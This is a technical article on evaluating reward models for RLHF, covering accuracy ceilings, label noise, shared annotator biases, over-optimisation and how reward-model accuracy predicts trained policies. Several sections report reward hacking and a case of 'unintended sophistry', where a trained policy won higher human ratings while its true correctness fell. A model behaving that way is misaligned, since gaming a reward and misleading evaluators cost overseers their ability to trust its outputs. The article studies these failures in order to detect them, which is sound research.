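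A model can score slightly above the range by chance. Suppose the agreement rate is 73%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The upper limit of 84% then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and an accuracy near 84% measured on 2,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.8 points. An excess of less than about 3 points is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong. If the excess is larger, the team can remove every held-out pair that has a near-copy in the training data and measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls back below the limit, that suggests leakage. If it stays high, the team should check whether it scored the model against majority votes but calculated the ceiling for single annotators.

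The labels used to compute the ceiling and the reference labels may also come from different people. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two groups of annotators who had labelled the same pairs in MultiPref, looking only at the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) on which each group was unanimous. The groups still disagreed substantially, even though their votes ranked six language models in the same order. If the ceiling comes from one such group and the reference labels from the other, a good model can appear far below a ceiling it could never reach.

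### Accuracy by level of agreement

A single accuracy figure mixes pairs that almost everyone agrees on with pairs whose labels no model could predict. Splitting the held-out set by level of agreement shows where the model is improving. In the invented example below, each of 2,000 held-out pairs has one reference vote and four other votes, and those four determine the pair's row.

| Four other votes | Pairs | Accuracy after 8,000 comparisons | Accuracy after 64,000 | Gain | 95% margin |
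|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 600 | 80% | 86% | +6.0 points | ±3.1 |
| 3–1 | 800 | 66% | 65% | −1.0 | ±3.2 |
| 2–2 | 600 | 52% | 49% | −3.0 | ±4.0 |
| All pairs | 2,000 | 66.0% | 66.5% | +0.5 | ±2.0 |

The model has clearly improved on the unanimous pairs, even though the overall curve looks flat. Chance could explain the drops in accuracy in the other two rows, and any model will score close to 50% on evenly split pairs, whatever it has learned.

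The reference vote must not count towards the grouping or towards the majority used to estimate a ceiling. Unanimity among four people is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since it happens by chance on one in eight pairs where opinion is evenly divided. The team should choose the groups before seeing the results, because with enough subgroups one will show an apparent gain by luck.

Dividing the pairs by annotators' stated strength of preference is cheaper. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's helpfulness model was 7.0 points more accurate overall than its safety model on the helpfulness test set. The difference was 16.1 points on pairs where annotators rated one response significantly better, but only 2.5 points on pairs they could barely separate.

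*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences, because people often reversed their slight ones when asked again. This gives a cleaner test, but it can't show whether a model has learned anything about close pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for strong and slight preferences keeps the cleaner test while also covering the close pairs.

The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses can't replace human votes in this analysis. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagree, using AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance, even when trained on every individual vote. Zhang and colleagues also built models that predict a spread of possible scores for each response. These had about the same pairwise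 accuracy and reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.65, still too unreliable for sorting individual pairs.

### Noise in the test labels

Wrong labels have different effects in the test set and in the training set. Suppose a random share e of the test labels point to the wrong response. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when they are both wrong:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e) + (1 − true accuracy) × e

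This simplifies to

measured accuracy = 0.5 + (true accuracy − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

If 15% of labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score 78%, and a perfect model will score 85%. More training data can't raise this 85% limit.

Gains along the curve shrink by the same factor, as in Dorner and Hardt's formula for comparing two models. At e = 15%, the factor is 0.7, so a true gain of 1.1 points appears as 0.77. Flipped labels don't affect how often two models disagree, so the smaller gain takes about twice as many held-out pairs to detect (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

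Running the formula backwards to get a corrected accuracy assumes that label errors are equally common on easy and hard pairs. Suppose a model is right on every pair in the easy half of a test set, where the labels are perfect, and on 80% of the hard half, where 30% of labels are wrong. Its true accuracy is 90% and the average label error rate is 15%, as before. But it will score 81%, which the formula would correct to 94%. Measuring agreement separately on easy and hard pairs reduces the error in the corrected accuracy.

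### Noise in the training labels

Random errors in the training labels mainly make the curve rise more slowly. Suppose 95% of people prefer response A to response B, and 15% of labels are then flipped at random. A will still win 81.5% of the comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the model's scores for A and B falls from 2.9 to 1.5, but A keeps the higher score, so accuracy on a clean test need not fall. However, the model needs more examples to learn the weaker preference.

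Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed how many more training examples are needed when labels are noisy. They studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns an implicit reward while training a language model on preferences, without a separate reward model. When the model's internal representations separate the two kinds of example well, accuracy stays high until the flip rate, e, approaches 50%. When they don't, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². The table applies this factor to training noise and the earlier formula to test noise.

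| Labels flipped | Measured accuracy if only the test set is noisy (true accuracy 90%) | Training data needed if only the training set is noisy | Extra doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1 × | 0 |
| 5% | 86% | 1.2 × | 0.3 |
| 15% | 78% | 2.0 × | 1.0 |
| 30% | 66% | 6.3 × | 2.6 |
| 40% | 58% | 25 × | 4.6 |

At a gain of 1.1 points per doubling of the training comparisons, flipping 15% of the training labels would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points. Flipping 15% of the test labels would lower the measured accuracy of a model that is 90% accurate by 12 points.

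Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of statements about an AI system's attitudes and goals, flipping between none and half of the labels. Accuracy withstood a higher flip rate on the set that the model separated more clearly. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets better and was more robust to flipped labels, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and was less robust. How much noisy labels reduce accuracy therefore depends on the base model as well as the data. However, these tasks were simple and had much clearer right answers than most comparisons between chatbot responses.

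Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on public preference data. After they flipped 30% of the labels, their reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. If the peak was 70%, accuracy would have fallen to between 55.2% and 66.8%, leaving between about a quarter and five sixths of the models' advantage over the 50% expected from guessing.

The base 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lost the most on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7% of its peak on that dataset, possibly because Meta had already used part of the data to train it. As the theory predicts, flipping more labels pulled the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%. On UltraFeedback this improved calibration, presumably because the original model was overconfident. The expected calibration error, the average distance between predicted probabilities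 and observed rates, fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested noise in graded labels by training Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2 with some of the labels replaced by random ones. HelpSteer2's labels run from −3 to +3 and show which response is better and by how much.

| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed (approximate) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
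|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The second column explains part of this robustness. A random label on a seven-point scale reverses a preference only three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels is much milder than flipping half of them. (In the last row another 14% of labels become ties, which leaves no information about the true preference.)

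Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels one step up or down the scale. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench score was 84.6%, about the same as with clean data. They call this systematic noise, but they chose the direction at random for each label, and a one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. The result shows that small, random errors in strength do little harm, but not what happens when annotators all lean the same way. Scores in this experiment ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% with no steady trend, so the drop to 80.4% after replacing a quarter of the labels could also be mostly chance.

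Natural disagreement, unlike artificial flips, is concentrated on particular pairs. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one the pairs with the lowest agreement, one a balanced range of agreement, and one a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 comparisons.

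The model trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement learned more slowly and was clearly the least accurate. This fits the theory of random flips, since the label on an evenly split pair, such as Gooding and Mansoor's example with 22 votes split 11 to 11, is close to a coin toss. The balanced set gave the highest accuracy, ahead of the set with the highest agreement. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model learns only superficial differences from pairs with an obvious winner.

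The models' scores for news summaries offer some support. The balanced model's scores correlated more strongly with expert ratings of relevance than the high-agreement model's did (a rank correlation of 0.74 against 0.51), but less strongly with ratings of factual consistency (0.35 against 0.75). The differences in accuracy between the top three models are harder to interpret, because a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.3 points and the random sample closely resembled the balanced one. The safest conclusion is that a team shouldn't train only on contested pairs, and that discarding all of them may not help either.

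### Errors that annotators share

Random errors partly cancel out as the dataset grows, but errors in a consistent direction don't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who share working conditions can drift in the same direction on certain kinds of prompt. If this drift raises the chance of choosing one response from 50% to 53%, the best-fitting score gap between the two responses moves from 0 to 0.12. With more comparisons, the model learns this biased gap more precisely.

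Biases of this kind are common in preference data. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs, as well as prefix bias, in which the opening of a response influences the choice too much. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 examples from the data behind four reward models and found that such superficial features were more common in the responses people had chosen. The reward models relied on those features more than people did.

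A held-out set labelled in the same way as the training set can't reveal a bias that both share. Suppose that in a fifth of all pairs, padding leads 70% of annotators to choose the worse response. A model that has learned to reward padding will match 70% of the labels on those pairs, while a model that ignores padding and picks the better response will match only 30%. If the two are equally accurate elsewhere, the model that ignores padding scores 8 points lower overall. Labelling by majority vote of three annotators widens the gap to about 11 points, because the majority chooses the padded response 78% of the time. The ceiling can't reveal the bias either, because it measures how predictable the annotators are, whether or not they are right.

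Finding a shared bias requires purpose-built test pairs. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited versions. It did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This 14-point difference shows a bias towards length that is barely visible in the overall figure. A team can run the same test at every training size. If accuracy on the shortened summaries stays flat or falls while the main curve rises, the extra comparisons are not correcting the bias.

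## What accuracy near the ceiling says about the trained policy

A reward model at the ceiling predicts annotators' choices as well as any model could on pairs like those in the held-out set. But reinforcement learning moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare or absent in those pairs, and the reward model has to score them too, so held-out accuracy alone can't show whether it is good enough to train the policy with.

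### Measuring again on the new policy's responses

Researchers measure how far a policy has moved by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For a policy that picks the best of N responses, the divergence is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Picking the best of 512 gives a divergence of 5.2. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained ended at 14, which best-of-N selection would reach only with about 3 million candidates. (The comparison is loose, because reinforcement learning moves a policy further than best-of-N does for the same average reward.)

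This movement changes both the accuracy and the agreement rate. Agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' labelers fell from about 70% on the supervised models' summaries to 60.4% (±5.9) on the trained policy's, and the larger reward model's accuracy fell from about 70% to 62.3%. The model still did about as well as another labeler, but its advantage over guessing shrank from about 20 percentage points to 12.

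The two reward models also agreed less often on the trained policy's pairs, ranking 71.4% of them the same way, compared with 78.8% of the supervised pairs. Labelers' errors on the test pairs can't explain this drop, since the comparison doesn't use their labels. The pairs may have been closer in quality, the scores less reliable, or both. Bai and colleagues similarly found that accuracy fell when both responses scored highly, as a trained policy's responses usually do.

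A team therefore needs fresh pairs from the new policy, with at least two votes each, to re-estimate both accuracy and the ceiling. Comparing the new accuracy with the old ceiling would make the reward model look worse than it is. About 70 pairs with two votes each would give a standard error similar to the 5.9 points on Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rate. About 600 would reduce it to 2 points.

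Accuracy on the policy's own responses can move in the opposite direction to accuracy on a public dataset. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying the share of training prompts with pairs of the policy's own responses. The other prompts kept their original responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A stronger reward model supplied all the labels, so the ceiling was 100%.

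| Prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

A team that tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the last model, which was the least accurate on the responses it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's scores rise but its responses don't improve.

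A reward model's accuracy can also fall during policy training. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions instead of text, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) began with a reward model that was accurate for the initial policy. Its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model with more weight on data that resembled the current policy's output restored its accuracy on that output. Three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary training stalled.

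### Over-optimisation

Training too hard against an imperfect reward model can make the policy worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a "gold" reward model stood in for people, the gold score first rose and then fell as they optimised against a smaller reward model. For best-of-N selection, they fitted the formula

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

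where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

A small loss of accuracy can make a policy's answers much worse. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses contain a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others. Only about 2% of random pairs include a flawed response, so getting all of these pairs wrong lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. But if the policy returns the highest-scoring of 64 responses, 47% of its answers will be flawed.

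Stiennon and colleagues found a weakness of this kind by testing their reward models on artificial summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice in 84.6% of cases. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, which was more accurate on ordinary pairs, did so in 58.4%.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out what accuracy would imply if the reward model's errors were harmless random noise. They assume that its score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. They solve the resulting equations numerically, but the equations also simplify to

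real share of a gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

The left-hand side is the fraction of a gain in the reward model's score that is a gain in true reward. It is 35% when accuracy is 70%, 65% when accuracy is 80%, and 90% when accuracy is 90%. Accuracy here means agreement with the true ranking, without annotator noise. Under these assumptions, further optimisation never lowers the true reward, but it raises the true reward by less than it raises the score.

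In experiments by Wen and colleagues, reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to different amounts of over-optimisation. With one gold model, the gold score barely fell as optimisation increased. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every reward model. Over-optimisation depends on whether the policy can find and exploit a reward model's errors, while accuracy measures only how many errors the model makes on the test pairs.

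### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Several projects have trained policies against many reward models and checked whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the policies, while Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used another reward model to judge them.

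| Study | Reward models | How the policy used them | Judge of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Gold reward model | 0.75 (rank) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Reinforcement learning | Gold reward model | 0.61 (rank) |
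| Shang and colleagues | 13 for each of four policies | Reinforcement learning | Gold reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (rank) |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | Gold reward model | −0.28 on the policy's responses, −0.51 on UltraFeedback |

The case for accuracy is strongest for best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. The 0.87 correlation in the first row comes from models with a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

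Frick and colleagues offer the most direct evidence, because real users judged the policies. They had each reward model rank 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on the resulting policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote them. Of all the measures computed on human preference data, pairwise accuracy best predicted how the policies ranked. The correlation was 0.77, but with only nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The policies also differed little, since the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the model they started from.

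Wen and colleagues varied their ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. They used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. Accuracy predicted policy performance fairly well overall, but policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could still perform very differently.

The results for reinforcement learning are weaker, and Razin and colleagues' theory helps explain why. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, the policy gets little signal to learn from. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores. An eightfold cut in variance therefore doubles this bound, even if the reward model still ranks every pair correctly.

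To test this, they built a sixth reward model by squeezing the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order. It was 100% accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across all six models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's improvement after one pass through the prompts, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94.

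This artificial model strongly influences the negative correlations for accuracy, so they need careful interpretation. Among the five ordinary models, variance rises with accuracy on the policy's responses, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable because more accurate models are usually harder to exploit in long training runs.

Shang and colleagues show that some reward model errors are harmless or even useful. In one simulation, the best response has a true reward of 1, a decent one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the decent response, training with the true rewards moves nearly all the probability onto it and then stalls. If the decent response is wrongly scored at −1, training leads directly to the best one. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores an error if the rejected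 response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* and report that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. This evidence is weaker because the policies were small T5 models and the other reward models used to judge them were only 70% to 78% accurate.

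*RewardBench 2* suggests that reinforcement learning needs a reward model with a minimum level of accuracy. The paper reports training policies with 17 reward models. Weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark, where guessing gives about 25%, produced policies that did about equally well. Policies did much worse when they and their reward model came from different base models, even if the reward model was a top scorer. Accuracy often rises by about 1 point each time the number of labelled comparisons doubles, so once a reward model has passed the minimum, the last few doublings may make no visible difference to the policy.

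The choice of test pairs affects how well accuracy predicts the outcome. Wen and colleagues found that, for reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted best on pairs of a top-ranked and a middling response. For best-of-N, pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better. Drawing the test responses from the starting policy lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. The experiment didn't test pairs from the policy after training, which are needed to show whether the reward model still works.

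### What more comparisons add to the policy

A team can also plot the policy's improvement, instead of accuracy, against the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues did this in September 2026 with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each training size, they tried best-of-N selection with different values of N and recorded the largest gain in the score given by the 70-billion-parameter gold model that had labelled the comparisons.

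Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the policy can't move far enough to use what the reward model has learned. When the data term is smaller, moving further only risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

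The best divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of M, the number of labelled comparisons. For best-of-N, the divergence is about log N − 1, so a team that doubles its comparisons can roughly double the number of candidates. The extra benefit is small because it grows with √(log M), which rises by only 3% between 64,000 and 128,000 comparisons.

With clean labels, the gains closely followed this square-root shape. Aouad and colleagues then drew labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. The formula a + b√(log M) still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation in gains, though a straight line in log M fitted about as well.

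The noisy run shows why the policy's improvement is worth plotting. Measured accuracy could not exceed 66.4%, because even a perfect copy of the gold model would match only that share of the noisy labels. The policy's gold score still kept the same upward trend as the number of comparisons grew. This has yet to be tested with human labels or actual reinforcement learning; the study used only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses.

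### When annotators agree and are wrong

A reward model at the ceiling also reproduces the annotators' shared mistakes, such as favouring long or confidently wrong answers, and optimisation can make such answers far more common. In the earlier example of flawed responses, suppose annotators prefer the flawed response in 60% of the pairs that contain one. A reward model that ranks flawed responses higher is then only 0.4 points more accurate overall than one that ranks them lower, but best-of-64 selection with the first model returns a flawed answer 47% of the time.

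*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a case from research on "unintended sophistry". After a policy was trained on a reward model learned from human preferences, human evaluators rated its performance 9.4 points higher, but its performance measured against the true answers fell by 1.8 points. New votes from the same evaluators would have confirmed the apparent improvement, so finding the problem required a different kind of label.

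For some tasks, a program can supply that label. Frick and colleagues took questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. They sampled 32 responses to each question from the same language model, dropped most questions that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. The most accurate reward model picked the correct response 69% of the time on average. On graduate-level science questions, no reward model exceeded 59%. A baseline that favours longer answers scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

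Each reward model also picked the best response from a growing number of candidates. On programming problems, many reward models eventually picked worse answers as that number grew. This is over-optimisation, with answers judged by whether the code worked.

A team can add accuracy on such pairs to its plot as a separate line. If accuracy against annotators keeps rising while this line stays flat or falls, the extra comparisons are probably teaching the model preferences that have little to do with correctness. It helps to have the annotators judge some of the same pairs, because their error rate shows whether the model learned the mistake from them.

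When no program can check the answers, experts can judge a random sample of responses from the policy before and after training. They need enough time and sources to verify claims, and they shouldn't know which version produced each response. If ordinary annotators prefer the trained policy and the experts don't, the team should look at what the annotators missed before buying more of their labels. The experts can also be wrong, especially on matters of taste, so they should record the specific error behind each judgement.
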